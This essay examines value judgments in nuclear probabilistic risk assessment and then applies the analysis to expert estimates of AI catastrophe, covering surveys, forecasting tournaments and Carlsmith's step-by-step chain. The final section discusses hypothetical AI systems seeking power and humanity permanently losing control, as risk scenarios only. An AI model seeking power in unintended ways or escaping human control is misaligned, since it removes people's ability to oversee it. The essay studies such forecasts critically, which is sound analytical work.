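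Suppose technology A kills one person four times a year and technology B kills 1,000 people once in 500 years. A kills four people a year on average and B kills two, so B is safer by expected deaths, the usual measure. But society generally minds one large accident more than many small ones, as Rasmussen's team acknowledged. One way to reflect this is to calculate a weighted risk, frequency × (deaths per accident)^k.

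| Power k | A | B | Safer technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected deaths) | 4 | 2 | B |
| 1.1 | 4 | 4 | About equal |
| 1.2 | 4 | 8 | A |
| 2 (deaths squared) | 4 | 2,000 | A |

Accident records can show how often A and B kill people, but they cannot show what k should be.

American regulators considered a rule of this kind. A 2025 history, NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes a 1980 proposal from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's outside advisers. The committee set k at 1.2 for deaths soon after an accident and at 1 for later cancer deaths. Under this rule, B is worse than A if its victims die soon after the accident, and better if they die of cancer decades later. The committee also suggested that reactor owners spend up to $5 million to avoid each weighted early death and $1 million to avoid each cancer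 death. An accident that caused 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 weighted deaths, so owners would spend up to about $20 billion to prevent it, compared with $1 billion to prevent 1,000 cancer deaths.

Few people would accept the result of squaring the deaths, which makes B as bad as a technology that kills 2,000 people a year one at a time. Over 500 years that technology would kill a million people, while B would kill 1,000. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on deaths alone is adequate, because an accident's importance also depends on what it leads people to expect. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it changed American nuclear power more than many deadly accidents have changed other industries.

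Counting every death equally is therefore defensible and does not by itself bias a PRA toward reactors. Rasmussen's team also published curves showing how often accidents of each size would happen, so a reader who preferred another value of k could apply it. Readers can't do this with a PRA that gives only an average or only a core damage frequency.

### Harms that drop out of the total

Unlike weighing a harm, leaving it out can only lower the calculated risk. The Reactor Safety Study's comparison of reactors with meteorites, which von Hippel (1981) thought was the study's most memorable feature, counted only early deaths. The study also left out sabotage. The NRC did the same in its draft safety goals in 1983, saying it had no basis for measuring that risk.

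In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) objected to the common definition of risk as a person's average yearly chance of death because it excludes injuries, birth defects, financial losses and damage to people's legal rights. She gave the example of people made ill by air pollution, who can seldom collect damages because they can seldom show which factory was responsible.

Contaminated land is the clearest case in reactor regulation, because the agency kept returning to it:

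- **1980:** The advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limit.
- **1986:** The NRC adopted safety goals that covered health only.
- **1997:** The staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how much land contamination could matter.
- **2000:** The staff advised against a numerical goal, because the tools for predicting contamination were weak, and suggested a qualitative statement instead. The commissioners did not adopt one.
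- **2013:** After Fukushima, the commissioners chose to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They declined to treat economic harm as equivalent to a threat to public health.

More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes after Fukushima, yet a calculation limited to early deaths would show almost no consequences from the accident. A regulator may have good reasons for ranking lives above land, but critics have shown that using early deaths to describe the total harm from reactors introduces a bias, because it understates that harm.

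Leaving out delayed deaths can also favor coal over nuclear power. The advisory committee cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a year's output of a large plant. Most of these deaths come slowly, so a comparison that counted only sudden deaths would leave out most of the harm from coal.

### Shrader-Frechette's wider case

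Shrader-Frechette made her first full argument against nuclear policy in *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980). *Nuclear Questions, Unclear Answers*, a review in *Reason*, summarized her as arguing that promoters of fission had used faulty scientific methods and logical fallacies, and that nuclear power violated due process. She thought the Price-Anderson Act's limit on what companies would pay denied accident victims a right, however unlikely the accident was. One of the fallacies was inferring "this risk is acceptable" from "this risk is small". Moving from that factual claim to a value judgment requires another premise about what people ought to put up with.

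*Risk and Rationality* argued that value judgments also enter the calculation itself. Analysts usually divide their work into identifying a hazard, estimating how much harm it does, and evaluating whether that harm is acceptable. Many engineers accepted that values affect the evaluation but held that the first two stages were neutral. Shrader-Frechette replied that analysts must decide which data to collect and choose the shape of any curve they extend beyond the data.

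Radiation gave her a good example. Scientists know roughly how many cancers high doses cause and have to extrapolate to low ones. For a million people who each receive 10 rads, the curves then in use gave these numbers of extra cancers (other than leukemia and one other type):

| Shape of the curve at low doses | Extra cancers per million people |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 560 |
| Linear-quadratic | 4,732 |
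| Linear | 10,630 |

The highest figure is 19 times the lowest. According to Shrader-Frechette, a National Academy of Sciences committee saw no reason to prefer one curve over another at low doses, and she concluded that the choice was a value judgment.

The example supports a weaker conclusion. The true number of cancers does not depend on anyone's values, and an analyst who cannot tell which of the three curves is right can report all three results or a weighted average (about 5,300 with equal weights). Values enter if the analyst picks one curve because underestimating cancers seems worse than overestimating them, or the reverse. Using one curve and hiding the others is a separate fault, because it overstates how much is known.

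The same confusion affects her account of Maxey Flats, a Kentucky burial site for radioactive waste. Scientists calculated in 1962 that plutonium there would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but within about ten years of the site's opening it had turned up two miles away. She called this an error of six orders of magnitude, but by her own figures the plutonium moved about 600 million times faster than predicted, an error of nearly nine orders. The episode is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasters' values caused the mistake.

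Her case is stronger where two groups agree on the facts. In 1977, UCS and a panel sponsored by the Ford Foundation each studied whether the United States should rely on nuclear power. They largely agreed on the data, but UCS advised against nuclear power and the Ford panel advised in favor of it. The Ford panel chose the option with the best average outcome, while UCS gave priority to avoiding the worst outcome. In the earlier example, the Ford panel's rule selects B and the UCS rule selects A.

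Neither rule follows from the data. A strict version of UCS's rule would reject B even if it killed 1,000 people only once in a billion years, since the worst case would be the same. The economist John Harsanyi objected to the rule in general on similar grounds, noting that it would forbid people to fly to a better job because the plane might crash. Defenders answer that the rule suits cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, so the disagreement again depends on how far one trusts the PRA.

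In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued, against other environmental philosophers, for weighing risks, costs and benefits, and said that environmentalists could use the method. She also disagreed with the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who treated risks as social constructs, and with engineers who thought risk figures were neutral. She called her own position "scientific proceduralism". It held that analysts should test risk models by their predictions and submit their judgments about which risks are acceptable to criticism by scientists and the people at risk.

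She also thought that disclosure was sometimes not enough, and that analysts should say when a choice is bad. If a utility argues for a new kind of reactor by assuming that demand for electricity will keep rising whatever the price, an analyst who lists this assumption beside more plausible ones and treats them all alike is, in her view, not being objective.

### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the most general argument about values in science. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. For example, we want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison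 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they accepted that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Let p be the chance that a plant is unsafe, L₁ the harm from calling an unsafe plant safe, and L₂ the harm from calling a safe plant unsafe. Calling the plant safe does less expected harm than calling it unsafe if p × L₁ is smaller than (1 − p) × L₂, that is, if p is below L₂ / (L₁ + L₂). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If calling an unsafe plant safe is 99 times worse, it is 1 percent. Two engineers who agree that p is 5 percent can therefore disagree about whether to call the plant safe if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

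The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability, such as 5 percent, and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that whoever reports 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent. The answer is weak, because a person can hold a degree of belief without first deciding to accept a statement about it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but reaches his conclusion another way. She argues that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must give their results.

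PRA is a good test of this dispute because its practitioners report probabilities, but only after making many smaller decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 tests a pump clearly failed twice and started late three times. Counting the late starts as failures raises its failure rate from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. If two such pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail rises more than sixfold. An analyst who worries more about missing a danger than about needless repairs will count the late starts.

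The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument with a similar case. Different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumors. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that values cannot be kept out entirely even when scientists are justifying their claims. She accepts that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not that they may take the place of evidence.

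This gives a usable test of bias. An analyst may count doubtful pump starts as failures because missing a fault would be serious, but it would be wrong to lower the failure rate because the plant needs its license. The quality-assurance memo for the Reactor Safety Study fails the test because its writer already had a conclusion in mind.

Some choices that look suspicious are easy to check. Analysts discard accident sequences below a cutoff frequency to keep the calculation manageable. If the cutoff were one in 10 million per year and an analyst discarded 200 sequences just below it, the total would be too low by up to two in 100,000 per year, or 40 percent of the 1975 study's core-melt estimate. Discarding sequences always makes the plant look safer, but analysts can lower the cutoff and recalculate until the total stops changing, and reviewers can ask for evidence that they did.

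Cautious inputs can make a PRA overstate risk. An engineer who sets a failure rate at three times its best estimate is following Rudner's advice, since overlooking a danger is usually worse than imagining one. But if five inputs are each tripled and then multiplied together, the result is 243 times the best estimate. A PRA that mixes cautious inputs with best estimates, as the 1975 study did, produces a total with no clear interpretation and can rank accidents in the wrong order. In 1986 the NRC's advisory committee recommended using best estimates and fully disclosing uncertainties, assumptions and omissions. This approach leaves the decision about how cautious to be until the end, where everyone can see it.

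### What lay people include in "risk"

Engineers often blamed public opposition to reactors on ignorance of the numbers. In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who later led the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), proposed using people's behavior to determine which risks are acceptable. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as those from skiing, at about 1,000 times the level they accept for imposed risks, such as those from power supply. Starr's method assumes that people find the risks they have lived with acceptable, but they may have had no alternative or may not have known about the risks.

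In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues asked residents of Eugene, Oregon, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The residents thought many of these were riskier than they should be, so existing risk levels were a poor guide to what they would accept. Two clusters of characteristics did much to explain the ratings. One was dread, which covers uncontrollable and catastrophic harms, and the other was how new or poorly understood the hazard seemed. Nuclear power scored high on both.

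A follow-up study compared members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, with risk specialists. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while the specialists ranked it twentieth. The League members expected it to cause about 20 deaths in an average year and about 100 times as many in a disastrous one. The specialists' figure for an average year was higher, at about 100 deaths. The specialists' rankings closely followed average yearly deaths, but the League members' did not.

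Ignorance of the death rate therefore cannot explain why the League members feared reactors. They also considered the possibility of catastrophe, which the expected number of deaths does not show. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette argued that the usual distinction between "actual" risk, which experts calculate, and "perceived" risk, which the public feels, is partly misguided because both involve value judgments.

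But lay people also make factual mistakes. The League members put deaths from smoking at about 7,000 a year, when the specialists' figure was 150,000. Their guess about deaths in a disastrous year with reactors was also a factual estimate, and it could have been wrong. The surveys show that a PRA does not measure everything the public means by risk, but not that it measures deaths badly.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and four colleagues questioned the search for an acceptable level of risk, because people choose between options that each have costs and benefits as well as risks. The same reactor might be a reasonable choice over a coal plant but not over a safer reactor that costs the same. The book compared professional judgment, formal analysis and reliance on past practice as ways to decide, and found that none was adequate alone.

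### Separating the estimate from the decision

The standard official reply is to separate risk assessment from risk management. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science and is unrelated to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, drew this distinction in a 1983 report on how agencies judged cancer-causing chemicals. Risk assessment estimates harm from scientific evidence, and risk management weighs that estimate against costs and other concerns. Under this division, agencies could be lenient or strict without altering the science.

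The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) listed about 50 points at which the evidence could not settle what an analyst should assume, and advised agencies to write guidelines for them in advance. This advice is useful for PRA because rules written beforehand would stop a plant owner from reworking only the unwelcome results, as TVA may have done at Watts Bar, even if the assumptions the rules fix are debatable.

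The division between analyst and decision maker also has limits. An analyst who reports only early deaths narrows what the decision maker can weigh, possibly without either of them noticing. The decision maker needs to be able to tell the analyst what to estimate.

Apostolakis defended PRA on different grounds. In a 1990 article in *Science*, he argued that the probabilities in a PRA are degrees of belief, which analysts should revise by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. On this view, relying on judgment to estimate them is not objectionable.

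This is a good answer to Rudner, since an analyst can state a belief without accepting a hypothesis. It is less helpful for deciding whose belief to use. Suppose two analysts think the core-melt rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 per reactor-year. One gives the higher rate a 50 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent, so their expected rates are about 50 and 11 per 100,000 reactor-years. After 1,000 reactor-years without a melt, Bayes' rule lowers these to about 28 and 5, but the ratio between them grows from 4.6 to 5.6. When accidents are rare, evidence can take a very long time to bring such beliefs together.

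Apostolakis's position refutes the claim that subjective inputs make PRA illegitimate, but it does not settle how to weigh deaths against loss of land, or one catastrophe against many small accidents. He wanted PRA to inform decisions without dictating them, so he left those questions to the decision maker, as Rasmussen's team had tried to do.

### One-tenth of one percent

In 1986 the NRC stated what it would accept. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life or health of any person, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways to make electricity. The agency gave two numerical objectives for judging whether plants met these goals:

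- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Recent industry guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, translates the 0.1 percent limits in the agency's safety goals into one prompt death per 2 million people per year and one cancer death per 500,000 people per year. The agency argued that 0.1 percent was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason for concern. Many industry commenters wanted 1 percent, but the commissioners adopted the lower figure, and the policy has not changed since.

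This value judgment is explicit, which makes it easier to criticize. The objectives set the permitted risk from reactors in proportion to existing dangers, so it would double if Americans became twice as likely to die in other accidents. They also limit the risk to an average person, however many people live nearby. At the maximum risk the cancer objective permits, a plant with 1,000 people within ten miles would cause one cancer death every 500 years, and a plant with 500,000 would cause one every year. The advisory committee had pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective concerned individuals and was unrelated to the number of people affected.

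The NRC had also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition of "large release" would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the agency gave up trying to define the term. The choice between limiting releases and limiting deaths thus changes what the regulator permits far more than most technical corrections to a PRA would.

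Even the choice of average can determine whether a plant meets a safety benchmark. Suppose the median estimate of a plant's core damage frequency is five in 100,000, with an uncertainty factor of ten either way. If the distribution is log-normal, the mean is about 13 in 100,000. The plant then meets the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 by the median but fails it by the mean. The NRC chose the mean, which is the right choice for estimating expected harm.

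The NRC called PRA numbers aids to judgment and said they were not a sole basis for licensing. This allows regulators to consider what a PRA leaves out. It also allows them to disregard an unwelcome number or rely on a convenient one unless the agency records its reasons, which it failed to do in the Davis-Besse case.

### Analysis with deliberation

The National Research Council revised its own advice in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*, which recommended that agencies combine analysis with deliberation among officials, specialists and the people a decision affects, from deciding what to study through explaining the results. Residents might ask about evacuation or the value of their homes, for example, and analysts would then estimate those effects. This meets the objection that the 1983 division left unanswered, because the public helps choose which harms the analysis covers.

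Apostolakis and Susan Pickett tried this approach in the late 1990s on a decision about cleaning up a contaminated site. Specialists estimated the effects of several options, stakeholders stated how much they cared about each effect, and the group then discussed the resulting rankings. The method shows where people disagree about facts and where they disagree about priorities. It works less well when the dispute is over whether to build a plant at all, because opponents may see their participation as consent. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and for reactor waste the people most affected may not have been born.

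The Part 53 rules of 2026 give applicants for American reactor licenses a larger part in these choices. According to Morgan Lewis, most safety criteria in the rules outside the traditional design-basis accidents rest on "comprehensive risk metrics". Applicants propose those metrics and the levels of performance to meet, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. This suits designs for which core damage has no clear meaning, such as reactors with liquid fuel. But it also means that the company seeking the license proposes which harms to measure, and the NRC's review becomes the main check on that choice.

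Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules. The dose limits and the linear dose-response curve behind them would stay the same. The proposal would change only how hard plants must try to keep doses below the limits. A better estimate of the cancer risk could inform that choice but could not determine it alone.

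## Probabilities of AI catastrophe drawn from expert opinion

The dispute over the probability of AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse, resembles the one over reactor risk figures. Reactor analysts have records of how often pumps and valves fail. No such records exist for AI systems turning against the people who run them, so nearly every published probability of AI catastrophe is an expert's opinion. Reactor analysts also rely on opinion to estimate crew errors, but they can at least observe some crews in a simulator.

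These figures reached a very large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, agreed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

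*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists other researchers' figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean about 1 percent a year and Williams's about 33 percent. Irving's figure cannot be converted to an annual rate because the statement the essay cites gives no time period.

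Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the group analyzed 1,580 responses.

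AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. When the group asked researchers the same question in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Across all three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers are not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure.

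In the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median estimate was 10 percent for catastrophe through human inability to control AI, but 5 percent for catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, which includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made it look more likely, much as drawing branches on a fault tree did in the 1978 experiment. Readers discussing the *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that one version of the question had a limit of 100 years. That explains some of the differences between versions but not this one, since neither of these two questions had a limit.

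The low response rate leaves room for a larger error. If only a quarter of the people who did not reply would have given 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be 28 percent, not 51. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts said its sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

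*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of selection. Before a Harvard event about the end of humanity, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a slightly altered version of the question. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI development.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answered the AI Impacts question. The models came from 33 developers, but their median answer was again 10 percent, and the spread was narrow. This agreement can be misleading because the models learned from much the same text, including the earlier surveys. Their answers are no more independent than those of reliability teams that take error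 rates from the same handbook.

### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get better estimates by having participants debate. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (FRI, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). Participants worked in teams and competed for prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but they did not.

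The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. FRI defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI specialists.

FRI followed up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. Both groups' views changed little after weeks of discussion.

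FRI now runs a standing panel, which it launched in November 2025 with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about the same 10 percent death toll under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

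| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel's figures specify a death toll, a date and a scenario, which is an improvement on a bare percentage. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, called the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s surveys the best attempt its writers knew of, but said that nobody knows the answer. After readers of FRI's *Introducing LEAP* objected, FRI corrected its presentation of a question that had asked panelists to predict other people's views rather than the state of the world.

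The definition of catastrophe can matter more than the choice of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). FRI's figure for the same year was 1 percent, but its threshold was more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

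Analysts also need to know how closely the 18 risks are linked before combining their probabilities. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the probability that at least one would do so would be 85 percent. If all 18 described the same few bad futures, the probability could be little more than 10 percent. Rasmussen's team faced the same uncertainty when it had to guess how strongly an earthquake would link the failures of two safety systems.

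### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the problem down much as a reactor analyst would. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes a single path to catastrophe by 2070, with a probability for each step that assumes all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
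| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Each number is his own judgment, but a reader who disagrees can see which one to change. Doubling the probability of the third step, for example, doubles the total.

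The way an analyst frames the steps can raise or lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. Someone who lists six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, and gives each an 80 percent chance, gets a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone else might list six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe and also give each an 80 percent chance. That person gets a 26 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so a 74 percent chance of catastrophe. Both calculations are correct, so the two people need to ask which list better describes the world.

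A chain also comes out too low if its author forgets that the early steps change the odds of the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that powerful AI is hard to control. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth steps have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 percent, and if it is easy, 10, 40 and 10 percent. The averages are 40, 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's numbers, and multiplying them gives 10 percent for the three steps together. The correct answer is 22 percent, the average of the products for the hard case (44 percent) and the easy case (0.4 percent), which raises the total for the whole chain from 5 percent to 11. Difficulty of control is a common cause, like a fire or bad management at a reactor. Carlsmith did correctly ask for each probability given the earlier steps, but people answering may not adjust far enough.

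A single chain also leaves out every other route to disaster, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. If people treat it as they treated the 1978 fault trees, they will give the missing routes too little weight. A long list of vivid AI disasters could instead raise their estimates.

Averaging different people's answers creates another difficulty. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on AI forecasts, Alex Bates treated each step as uncertain over a wide range. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent, and he argued that the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. Critics in an online discussion objected to his use of geometric means, which multiply the answers and take a root.

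The square-root rule that Lewis's reviewers attacked in 1978 takes the geometric mean of two numbers. FRI's skeptics put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12 percent and its concerned participants put it at 20 percent. The geometric mean of these estimates is 1.5 percent, while the ordinary average is 10 percent. The ordinary average is right for anyone who gives the two groups equal credence and wants the expected harm. Bates could still be correct that most plausible futures are fairly safe, just as a reactor's median risk can meet a benchmark that its mean risk exceeds. However, one wildly mistaken pessimist can dominate the ordinary average.

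### The case against using these numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known objection, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in July 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). They considered the possible sources of a trustworthy probability and argued that none exist for AI catastrophe.

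An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of many similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor found no class of past events that resembles extinction by AI. Von Hippel doubted reactor risk estimates that were far below what experience could test. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism goes further, because reactor critics could count past core meltdowns, while it is unclear which events to count for AI.

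Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike because they have a tested theory of how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave or how societies would respond. Fault trees fall somewhere in between, because failure records provide data for many of their branches. Carlsmith's chain has similar logic but no data for any of its branches.

That leaves the judgment of people with a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that success on ordinary questions proves little about forecasts of very rare events. The tournament's extinction estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent show how hard such forecasts would be to check. If 100 comparable risks each had a 3 percent probability, three would be expected to happen, and there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did. If each had a 0.38 percent probability, there would be a 68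 percent chance that none did. The outcomes of 100 such risks would usually show which estimate was more accurate, but for human extinction there is only one outcome to observe.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They thought a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of an estimate that reasonable people can reject. Ayoub and his colleagues gave reactor designers similar advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology that can have large effects, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species.

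In September 2026 other critics objected more to how people would interpret the figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* added that most insiders who fear extinction know little about the fields, such as biology, through which they expect it to come. The NRC faced a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary, although the reactor figure reassured the public and Hubinger's alarms it. Hubinger's figure also had no upper bound and came without a published calculation, so outsiders had even less to check.

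### Replies to the objection

The most common reply is that refusing to estimate still implies an estimate, because governments have to decide whether to restrict AI and doing nothing is also a decision. A reader who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil argued that if forecasts are too unreliable to show that the risk is high, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse.

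Even if everybody acts on some implied probability of extinction, that does not show which probability to use. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of extinction. If we value each of the world's 8.3 billion people at only $1 million, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of extinction is above about one in 400,000. A government that refuses is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it doubts that the safeguard would work or thinks it has no right to impose it. But the same calculation would justify spending heavily on almost any imaginable disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted that governments do not worry much about alien invasions.

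A more practical reply is that a wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. In the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, a doctoral student called his method for estimating AI risk more or less standard probabilistic risk assessment. He first found the thresholds at which a decision would change. If a policy is worthwhile at any extinction risk above 0.1 percent, both groups in the tournament support it despite their disagreement about the risk. If it is worthwhile only above 1 percent, the superforecasters reject it and the specialists accept it. Comparing the range with the threshold also shows when more research would help. The method works only if the range contains the true figure, and none of the seven soil engineers' ranges did.

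*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that stating probabilities also makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. In the 2024 Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, the host said Kapoor had misunderstood the basics of Bayesian probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief and needs no reference class. Apostolakis had defended reactor PRA the same way in 1990. Both defenses leave open whose belief a government should use.

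Some pollsters have asked respondents to rate the risk in words instead of percentages. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33 percent found it somewhat plausible (Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026)). These ratings imply less precision than percentages, but two people who both say "somewhat plausible" may mean 2 percent and 40 percent, and nobody can use either rating in a cost-benefit calculation.

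### What the forecasters' record can settle

Forecasters have a track record on AI progress, though not on catastrophe, and they have often underestimated progress. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest a bias, although different people answered each time. The dates themselves are also uncertain. When AI Impacts asked the latest group about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2098.

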